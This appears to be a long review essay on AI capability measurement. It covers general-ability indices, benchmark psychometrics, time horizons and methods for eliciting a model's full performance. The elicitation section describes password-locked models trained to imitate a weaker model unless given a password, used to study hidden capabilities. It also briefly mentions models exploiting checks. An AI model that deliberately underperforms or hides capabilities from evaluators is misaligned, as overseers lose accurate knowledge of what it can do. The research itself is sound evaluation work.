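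Some of the remaining variation has a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch, who applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data. This method finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burnham's first component roughly matched Epoch's capability number. The second, which he named "Claudiness", separated models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

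This does little harm to comparisons between models that are far apart. But the ten best models in the Epoch data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier. When models are that close, their order can depend on how many coding benchmarks the data happen to contain.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks instead of collecting published scores. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The team then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. The models barely differed on four of the eight, and on the other four their rankings disagreed with those from an older project, HELM, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. The two projects had only three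 models in common, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much prompts matter.

If reasoning and knowledge are separate capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Summarisation was the only capability group distinct from the others.

The team then looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, it fitted one statistical model that gave every AI model a single ability for both, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. It hid 20% of the answers and scored each statistical model's predictions of them by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, by 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks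 and by 0.011 for mixed pairs. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The method can detect real differences, since the gain was 0.062 when the team paired refusal benchmarks with benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests.

These results support the idea of a single scale but cast doubt on the names people give to scores. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests rank models the same way, one number summarises both well, but nothing in the scores justifies calling that number "reasoning". Desai and colleagues add that they didn't subtract the general tendency of some models to do better at everything, which may hide narrower differences.

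They also found that a benchmark's scoring format can matter more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team sorted scoring formats into just two groups, benchmarks that use a language model as judge and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with other refusal benchmarks. All the tasks were single exchanges, so we can't tell from this study whether tests of AI agents, which act over many steps, show the same pattern.

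Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used far more models and fewer benchmarks. They took question-level results for more than 4,000 open models on the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They compared six proposed sets of hidden abilities using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set can account for the correlations between answers.

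| Proposed structure | Mismatch with the correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) | AUC on hidden answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
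| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure matches the correlations best but predicts hidden answers poorly, which suggests that its extra flexibility let it fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred the fifth, which psychologists call a bifactor model, where the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability and on one specific to the benchmark. They conclude that a strong general factor is real, but that it is untenable to treat everything as one dimension or to treat the benchmarks as independent.

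In all six structures, some pairs of questions remained correlated after the team accounted for every ability in the structure. A scale of this kind treats each answer as separate evidence about a model, so these remaining correlations can make its scores look more precise than they are. For example, two questions that share a quirk, such as an unusual answer format, provide less evidence than two questions that don't.

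Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave an order much like the leaderboard's (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the way people build, tune and submit models. Part of the change may instead reflect real ability, because a model can rank high on the leaderboard by being unusually good at something the general factor leaves out, such as following instructions.

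### When the general factor may be model size

A strong general factor doesn't have to be a capability. Suppose researchers gave reading and arithmetic tests to children aged 5 to 15. The scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children do better at both. A factor analysis that left out age would find one large "ability" factor, much of which would reflect differences in age.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) raises the same worry about model size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that developers set by training. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard range from under 1 billion parameters to more than 140 billion. Factor analysis extracts whatever makes scores rise and fall together, so the resulting factor can easily reflect size and be mistaken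 for intelligence.

Kearns used results for 4,395 of these models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles. The average rank correlation between task sets was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from model size, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task set still tend to do well on the others.

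His structured capabilities model puts size in explicitly. For model j, with n parameters, it has two steps:

capabilities of j = w × log n + an error specific to j

transformed scores of j = L × (capabilities of j) + an error for each task set

Here w determines how much each capability grows with size, and L determines how much each task set depends on each capability. The transformation is the logit, adjusted for lucky guesses, which makes the relation between capability and score S-shaped. Older factor models leave out log n. A competing approach, observational scaling laws, extracts capabilities with principal component analysis. This method has no separate error for each task set, so a quirk in one set's instructions can end up in the capability estimates.

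An ordinary factor model of the raw scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out of the model, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. This counts against his interpretation that the structured model removed a stand-in for size, as does the fact that all three of its factors still correlate with size. Whether these data appear to have one big dimension or two therefore depends partly on the curve a researcher assumes between capability and score.

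To test prediction, Kearns hid one task set at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He learned how the hidden set related to those capabilities from the lowest 80% of its scores, then predicted the top 20%. This is a demanding test, and it resembles how people extrapolate to stronger models. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for model size alone. The lead over observational scaling laws could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and one task set, on temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of it. The much larger lead over size alone is better evidence that a model's results on other tests provide information that its size doesn't.

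### Equal capability, unequal scores

Measurement invariance means that equally capable systems have the same expected score on a test, whichever group they belong to. Suppose models P and Q come from different developers and both have a capability of 2. A coding benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, so both should score 50%. But P's developer trained it heavily on code, and P scores 62% while Q scores 38%. In effect, the benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 for P's family and 2.5 for Q's. On a mathematics benchmark of the same nominal difficulty, the results are reversed.

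An index with one benchmark of each kind puts models P and Q both at 2. If evaluators add three more coding benchmarks like the first and hold the difficulties fixed, P's estimate rises to about 2.3 and Q's falls to about 1.7, even though neither model has changed.

The SWE-bench and GeoBench results look like milder versions of this. The leaderboard data contain another case. According to Hardy and colleagues, models with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark, after controls for size and other features. By comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor. Instruction tuning was also associated with a fall of 1.03 units on the ability specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, although that estimate was much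 less stable. Two models with equal general ability can therefore score quite differently on both benchmarks if only one has had this tuning. Release date can matter in the same way, as it did for most of the anchors that Zhu could test.

To find items that unfairly favour one group, psychometricians match test-takers from two groups by their scores on the rest of the test and check whether they still differ on the suspect item. This works if most of the other items are fair to both groups. If half the items in a benchmark collection favour one model family, the matching is biased too.

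A poor harness produces the same pattern as an unfair item. If it handles one developer's models badly, they will score lower than their capability warrants, and an invariance check may catch this by comparing them with other developers' models. But if elicitation fails for all of the strongest models, the check may miss the problem because there are no unaffected models of similar capability to compare them with.

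### Where the units come from

A scale that only ranks models is enough to tell whether one is better than another. We need an interval scale to tell whether the latest release was a bigger step than the one before, or whether progress is speeding up. One unit on an interval scale is the same amount everywhere, as in Celsius, where the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°.

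In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that AI scores support the first kind of question but not the second, because the link function sets the intervals by assumption. With Epoch's curve and a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are spaced one unit apart. With a straight line, which fits Epoch's data about equally well, the step from 50% to 73% is roughly three times as large as the one from 88% to 95%.

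Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem on its own. The plausible curves are all nearly straight in the middle, so changing the curve would shift neighbouring models slightly without changing the overall picture. He points out that Epoch's index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so a graph of ranks would look much the same.

He relies more on a second assumption, that the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape and differ only in position and stretch. Suppose benchmark B's curve is benchmark A's curve shifted towards higher difficulty. Then a model that scores 30% on A is as far from one that scores 30% on B as a model that scores 70% on A is from one that scores 70% on B. With many benchmarks, equal distances like these fix the unit.

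If benchmarks don't share a curve shape, the capability scale has no fixed unit. Suppose each benchmark can have its own curve, as long as better models score higher. We can then replace each model's capability C with e^C and redraw every curve so that each model keeps the same expected score. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would now have capabilities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Both scales fit any test results equally well, but steady progress on the first is exponential progress on the second. Only the order of the models is the same on both. Mokken scaling, a family of psychometric methods that make only this weak assumption, yields only an order. Lewis doubts that AI benchmarks share one shape, since in practice they follow the S-curve only approximately.

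METR's time horizons show how much the apparent size of an advance can depend on the choice of axis. Lewis quotes 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. If each doubling counts as an equal step, it was about 1.3 steps. Lewis finds the first reading absurd and suggests that the trend may be exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. The trend would then partly reflect how people's working time relates to difficulty. He grants that this is a matter of interpretation. A horizon in minutes is still a good measure of time, but how capability relates to it remains an open question.

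This objection is older than AI testing. According to Lewis, the psychologist Joel Michell argued that psychometric testers presume traits such as intelligence are quantities, by adopting statistical models that treat them as quantities. Michell also noticed that these models, oddly, need imperfect questions to measure the distances between people. Perfect questions, which everyone below a certain ability fails and everyone above it passes, would only put people in order. The intervals come entirely from questions that people of a given ability sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong.

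Lewis offers a partial defence. A success rate of 70% carries more information than a bare pass, so a perfect question may be less informative than an imperfect one. But the defence works only if the mix of successes and failures reflects ability rather than an unrelated source of error. An AI model may fail some questions because the harness drops part of a conversation or mangles an answer, in which case the distances on the scale depend partly on the harness.

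One way to get a real unit is to use Rasch's version of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope. One extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success on every question by about 2.7. Benchmarks with equal slopes are hard to find, and Lewis thinks that even with them, evaluators would have a sound scale only for the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly. Equal steps on that scale would not necessarily be equal steps in mathematical ability.

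School testing has the same problem with vertical scaling. Lewis says the results depend on the method. With one method, children seem to learn faster as they get older, with another they seem to slow down, and there is little evidence to decide between the two. School testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of children answering each one, which is far more data than Epoch has.

On Epoch's scale, the jump from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's sense of the change, or that the early models had too little data. Lewis argues that the intervals are artefacts of the modelling assumptions and that there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

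If we assume nothing about the curves, the data establish only the order of the models, but hardly anyone assumes that little. Lewis himself says that capability is surely closer to proportional to Epoch's index than to the index raised to the power of 250, and that people can often tell a very large gap from a small one. So the order of models and the existence of very large gaps are fairly safe conclusions. Claims that one gap is 30% bigger than another, or that a trend has changed slope, depend on the assumption that the curves share a shape, which a good overall fit doesn't establish.

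### Tests made for the models of the day

Benchmark builders want tests that separate current models. Ho and colleagues say Epoch's collection prioritizes benchmarks that are widely used, economically relevant and not yet saturated, meaning that the best models still score below the ceiling. This is sensible, but it also means that models' scores help determine which tests they take next.

Lewis explains the risk with an extreme case, a scale that counts ranks, on which the speed of apparent progress depends on how many releases it is divided into. A developer with a model far ahead of all others would raise the top of the scale by one if it released that model in one go, but by a hundred if it released a hundred small improvements on the way there in the same period.

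Epoch's scale is much better than a count of ranks, because the fit estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models. If real progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, scores on each new benchmark would still climb quickly, but the fit should give those benchmarks steep slopes and show only small gains in capability. It can do this reliably only if the curves share a shape, so the fourth assumption depends on the third.

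A change in the content of the tests is harder to correct. If builders add coding benchmarks because models are improving fastest at coding, the general number reflects coding more heavily, as it did for P and Q. Lewis calls this a rotation of the axis. The fit can't show this change in what the number means, because it gives each model only one number.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two joined straight lines to frontier models' capabilities over time. They estimated the breakpoint from the data and found it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. They consider this consistent with METR's finding that the time horizon's doubling time may have dropped from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of about 1.75 times.

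Their rule was to report an acceleration only if the speed at least doubled, and the 1.95-fold increase falls just short. When they tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% with the noise and the period covered. If a real doubling had a 50% chance beforehand and the method never missed one, a positive result would raise the probability only to about 72%.

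False alarms of this kind come from noise, but Lewis proposes a systematic cause. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Around the same time, benchmark builders released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. If these benchmarks made the general axis reflect reasoning more heavily, reasoning models would seem to have gained more general capability than they had.

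In support, Lewis compared the slopes in Epoch's fit. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch applies to large values. The benchmarks therefore changed at about the right time to explain the apparent acceleration, but this doesn't show that they caused it, since the fit is supposed to allow for steeper slopes. Lewis acknowledges this, and also notes that his cut-off date was arbitrary, that he had to look up some release dates himself, and that older benchmarks might look less steep simply because most of the models in the data are too good for them.

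Epoch has compared its index with three other measures. A set of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizons both show a speed-up around 2024, but WeirdML doesn't. Lewis argues that his explanation also predicts these results, although two of the three measures seem to support a real acceleration. WeirdML is a single test with a fairly gentle slope, so no switch from older to newer tests could bend its trend. In the mathematics set, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than those of the later ones. Lewis thinks the bend in that set is smaller than in the full index, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

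For time horizons, he points out that the easiest quarter or so of METR's tasks are very short, single-step software tasks, while most of the rest are longer. The raw share of tasks that models complete starts rising faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a model has to get every step right. If one model succeeds at 90% of individual steps and another at 95%, they complete a ten-step task about 35% and 60% of the time, so a 5-point gap on each step becomes a 25-point gap on the whole task.

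Lewis illustrates how the seam can distort a fitted curve. If all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to successes, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task, but weaker evidence about the trend. In METR's formula, a model succeeds half the time at its horizon whatever the slope, so the seam can bend the trend only by distorting the fit. It would have to distort the fit differently before and after 2024, but the example covers only one model, from 2026.

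Ho and colleagues have shown that capability on their scale rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Lewis has shown that the tests changed at the same time and that Epoch's cross-checks share some of the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He hasn't shown that progress was steady. Refitting the index with only the older benchmarks would be an obvious next step, but he didn't try it because, with so little data, the acceleration might disappear even if it were real.

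Both accounts are compatible with the narrower claim that reasoning models brought faster gains on mathematics, coding and other multi-step problems. Every model that advanced Epoch's frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The broader claim that capability in general improved faster would require the gains to appear also on tests that were written before reasoning models existed and that the newest models haven't saturated. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so few tests qualify.

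## What does elicitation need in order to work, and what runs out as models improve?

Epoch's scale and METR's time horizons both take test scores as given, but those scores depend on how well evaluators elicited each model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

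To elicit a capability, evaluators can write better prompts, give the model tools and a better harness, let it use more compute, train it on examples of good work, or reward it for good answers. Each method requires something from the evaluators that they may not be able to provide when the model is better at the task than they are.

### Prompts

A prompt can tell a model to plan before acting or to split a task into parts. Seemingly irrelevant details can also affect its answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

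To write a good prompt, the evaluator has to know a good strategy for the task that also suits the model. METR's example guidelines for elicitation (2024) list mistakes that agents make by working as a person would, such as using a graphical interface when typed commands would be easier for them. If the model is already better at the task than the evaluator, the evaluator's advice may make it perform worse. Another language model can search for better prompts, but it has to compare them by their results, so somebody must be able to check the answers.

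A prompt can also help too much. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, an evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. For harder tasks, it's less clear whether a prompt supplies the capability. For example, finding a good strategy might be most of the work in a difficult proof, so a prompt that includes one might give away much of what the test is meant to measure.

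Trying many prompts and keeping the best score can make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, but the same prompt will average 50% on new questions.

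The remedy is to reserve some questions for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets of questions. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

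### Tools and the harness

Tools let a model do things it can't do by writing text alone, such as run a program. The rest of the harness determines what input the model gets at each step, which matters most when a task takes many steps.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Both harnesses provided all the information needed to solve the games, but only the Provider Adapter retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

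| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The quoted 37-point difference is between the best score in each column. At low effort, the difference is about 80 points. Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it greatly with the Standard harness. More effort doesn't always help, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort on the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (small chunks of text used to measure model usage) with the adapter. This fits ARC Prize's explanation that the adapter lets the model reuse its earlier work.

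ARC Prize now publishes both Standard and adapter scores. The Standard score is the one to use for comparing Astra with other developers' models, while the adapter score better shows whether Astra can learn the rules of these games at all. For a buyer, the more relevant score is from whichever harness is closer to the one they will use.

Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all models' answers the same way. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on whether they want to compare models or find out what one model can do.

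ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

A developer's own harness isn't always the best one. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with METR's own harness, but under an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness. A simple harness that condensed long histories also seemed to do worse than METR's, although condensing was half of what the adapter did for Astra. METR couldn't run all the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the simple one. Still, nobody could have predicted from these results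 that Astra would gain so much from a harness of this kind.

Outside evaluators therefore depend partly on what developers tell them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared every elicitation technique and internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true and didn't verify it independently.

### More computing at test time

With more compute, a model can reason for longer, take more steps or make several attempts. Evaluators need to supply that compute, and the amount a model can use has been growing. AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different compute limits. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25% when the limits were higher, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. Models needed more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, and newer models gained more from the extra compute.

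*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that newer models keep improving up to larger token budgets, though the gain per token shows no consistent trend over time. An evaluator who gives every model the same token limit to compare them fairly will therefore underestimate the strongest ones most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the limit also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

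Elicitation with larger budgets can be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how it configured the agent.

Extra attempts help only if the evaluator can recognise a good one. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 92% for 50 attempts. For a programming task with reliable automatic tests, the evaluator can run all 50 programs and keep one that passes. Without such a check, an answer picked at random from the 50 is still right only 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

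### Training on demonstrations

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Good examples may bring out a capability that prompts don't. Evaluators rarely know whether a model has such a capability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models that they knew had one.

Researchers trained each model to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model to imitate Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much performance they had failed to recover, which evaluators of ordinary models can't do.

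The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, which was far stronger than the models in the experiment. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

Training a model on demonstrations of mathematics problems from one level of difficulty also restored its performance on the other levels. People might therefore be able to evaluate stronger models by demonstrating easy problems and relying on the training to carry over to hard ones. But the training didn't work well when the demonstrations came from a subject in which the model had never underperformed, so people would need easy problems on which the model also underperforms.

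Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, were much less effective. Models trained on them did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

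Even correct demonstrations can fail to elicit a model's full ability. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, training on reference explanations left a large gap between the model's elicited performance and its hidden skill. The team thinks this is because it had built that skill by reinforcement learning, which produced better results than imitating the reference explanations could. The gap almost disappeared when the team used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, but an evaluator testing a real model wouldn't have those answers.

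These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The team had trained the hidden skill on the same task it later tested, which may have made the skill unusually easy to elicit. In a further experiment, tiny models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later, though a fairly small number of demonstrations was still enough.

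### Rewarding good answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The method works without demonstrations of the task, but someone has to score the answers, and the model has to get some right before training starts.

Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance this way in programming and in explaining code errors, as long as their locked model imitated a good enough weak model; a model that produced random tokens learned nothing. They recovered less in mathematics, because the weak model, Pythia-1B, is so bad at it that the locked model rarely found a good solution to reinforce.

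Expert iteration, one of their methods, depends heavily on how often the model is right at the start. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems, and the team trained it on the best 64 answers. Suppose 1% of its answers are right. The best 64 will then include all six or so correct answers, making about 10% of the training examples correct. If the model learns to match that rate, the next round will produce about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. But if only one answer in 10,000 is right, a round has just a 6% chance of producing any correct answers.

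The locked models had an advantage here too. The team had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, so even poor answers were attempts at the right kind of answer. A real model might never try the approach that would reveal its capability, which would leave the evaluator with nothing to reward.

### When the teacher is weaker than the student

The Llama 7B result raises the question of how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using weak supervision to elicit the capabilities of stronger models. A strong model can outperform its teacher because it may be easier to learn to do the task correctly than to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is probably why their models outperformed Llama 7B.

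More recent theory gives conditions under which this works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on the teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the result doesn't guarantee any improvement. An evaluator can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, so the result could be useful for tasks that nobody can check, provided the evaluator has grounds for believing its assumptions. It doesn't show how close the student is to its own best performance, because it only compares the student with its teacher.

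The same work finds that the teacher has to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student will eventually learn the teacher's mistakes. An evaluator would normally decide when to stop by testing the student on questions with known answers, but there are none when the teacher is the best judge available.

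### A task that nobody can demonstrate or check

Suppose a research funder asks a model which of two proposals would lead to more important discoveries. The funder pays for only one proposal in each pair, so nobody learns what the other would have achieved. A panel of experts picks the better proposal 70% of the time. At its best, the model would pick it 90% of the time, but the funder doesn't know either figure.

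Good demonstrations run out first. The funder can show the model the panel's past choices, but 30% of them are wrong and nobody knows which. Training on them may teach the model to predict the panel's choices rather than judge the proposals. The funder can still write prompts about what makes a good proposal, let the model search the literature and pay for more compute. Any of these might improve the model's judgement, but the funder cannot measure whether they did.

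Reinforcement learning could make the model worse. Suppose the funder rewards it for agreeing with the panel, and the model and the panel make their mistakes independently. At its best, the model agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

A model that predicted the panel perfectly would agree with it 100% of the time but be right only 70% of the time. So the rewards favour a model that gives the panel's answer even when its own judgement is better.

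Using the panel's choices as the answer key for a test has a similar effect. A second panel as good as the first would score 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), the model at its best would score 66%, and a model that was always right would score 70%, so only 12 points would separate expert level from perfection.

The funder could still learn something from these numbers. Suppose two equally good panels agree 58% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they do better than chance, each must be right 70% of the time. The model's 66% agreement then implies that it is right 90% of the time. In principle, weak judges can measure a model better than themselves. But the calculation depends on independent mistakes, and a language model that learned from experts' writing may share their prejudices. Shared mistakes raise agreement just as better judgement does, so the funder couldn't be sure which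 had raised it.

Programming is easier to evaluate because people can often check answers that they couldn't have produced. Evaluators may run out of programmers who can match the model long before they run out of tests that its programs must pass. Checks matter more than demonstrations for this reason, and because several methods depend on them. If evaluators can no longer check answers, they lose reinforcement learning, automatic prompt search and the ability to choose among many attempts all at once. (A check may also fail because a model has learned to exploit it, which is a separate problem.)

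### When can an evaluator stop?

Evaluators can plot performance against elicitation effort, such as the computing budget or the number of prompts they tried. If the curve is still rising, the model's best performance is higher than anything measured so far. If it has flattened, more of the same effort probably won't help. METR (2026) considers a single score acceptable when performance hardly changes with spending. When extra spending improves performance a lot, the metric has to take the spending into account.

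For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that the budget was large enough for that model and harness. Some models' scores rose again near the end of the budget, but only because the harness reminded them to submit their work when they were almost out of tokens.

A model's scores can plateau under one elicitation method and still rise under another. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to medium added 21 points, and going from medium to high added 16, but the next two steps added only 4.5 and 3.4. An evaluator who saw only these scores might have concluded that Astra's limit on these games was in the sixties. With the adapter, Astra scored above 96% at every effort level.

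More runs wouldn't have revealed the adapter's score either, even if they had measured Astra's 62.7% to a tenth of a point. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* introduces optstop, a tool that keeps testing a model on questions where its performance is still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money that evaluators could spend on trying other setups, but optstop can only help them decide when they know one setup's score precisely enough.

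METR's 2024 guidelines contain an explicit rule for when to stop elicitation. Evaluators work on a set of practice tasks and sort the model's failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have easy fixes that work on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt performance on others. For example, checking every step prevents mistakes but can use up the budget.

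Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and have either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the five biggest causes and found new types emerging. They then run the final test, where they again correct spurious failures but count real ones against the model.

It is hard to decide which failures are real. METR's examples of real failures include trouble using information from earlier in a task and trouble fitting everything important from a long task into the model's limited context. The Provider Adapter addressed problems of this kind. An evaluator could have applied the rule correctly to Astra in the Standard harness and still counted such failures as limits of the model. METR does say that an inadequate harness may cause real failures, and it describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it hadn't yet used in a full evaluation.

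Reading failed runs is still worthwhile. When METR did this for an earlier version of Codex-Max, it found tasks with unclear instructions and tasks that required tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven flawed tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because it looked for flaws only in tasks the model had failed. This kind of review also gets harder as models improve, because a reviewer who can't do a task may not be able to tell why the model failed it.

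AISI's protocol is mostly about running elicitation as a proper experiment. Researchers should establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data separate from tuning data. They should fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report failed attempts so colleagues don't repeat them.

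AISI also uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. This suggests that evaluators could set a more modest goal and measure what a certain kind of attacker could get from the model with a given amount of money and expertise, rather than look for its best possible performance. But an attacker may need very little of either, since OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol that changing two settings can be enough to triple a score.

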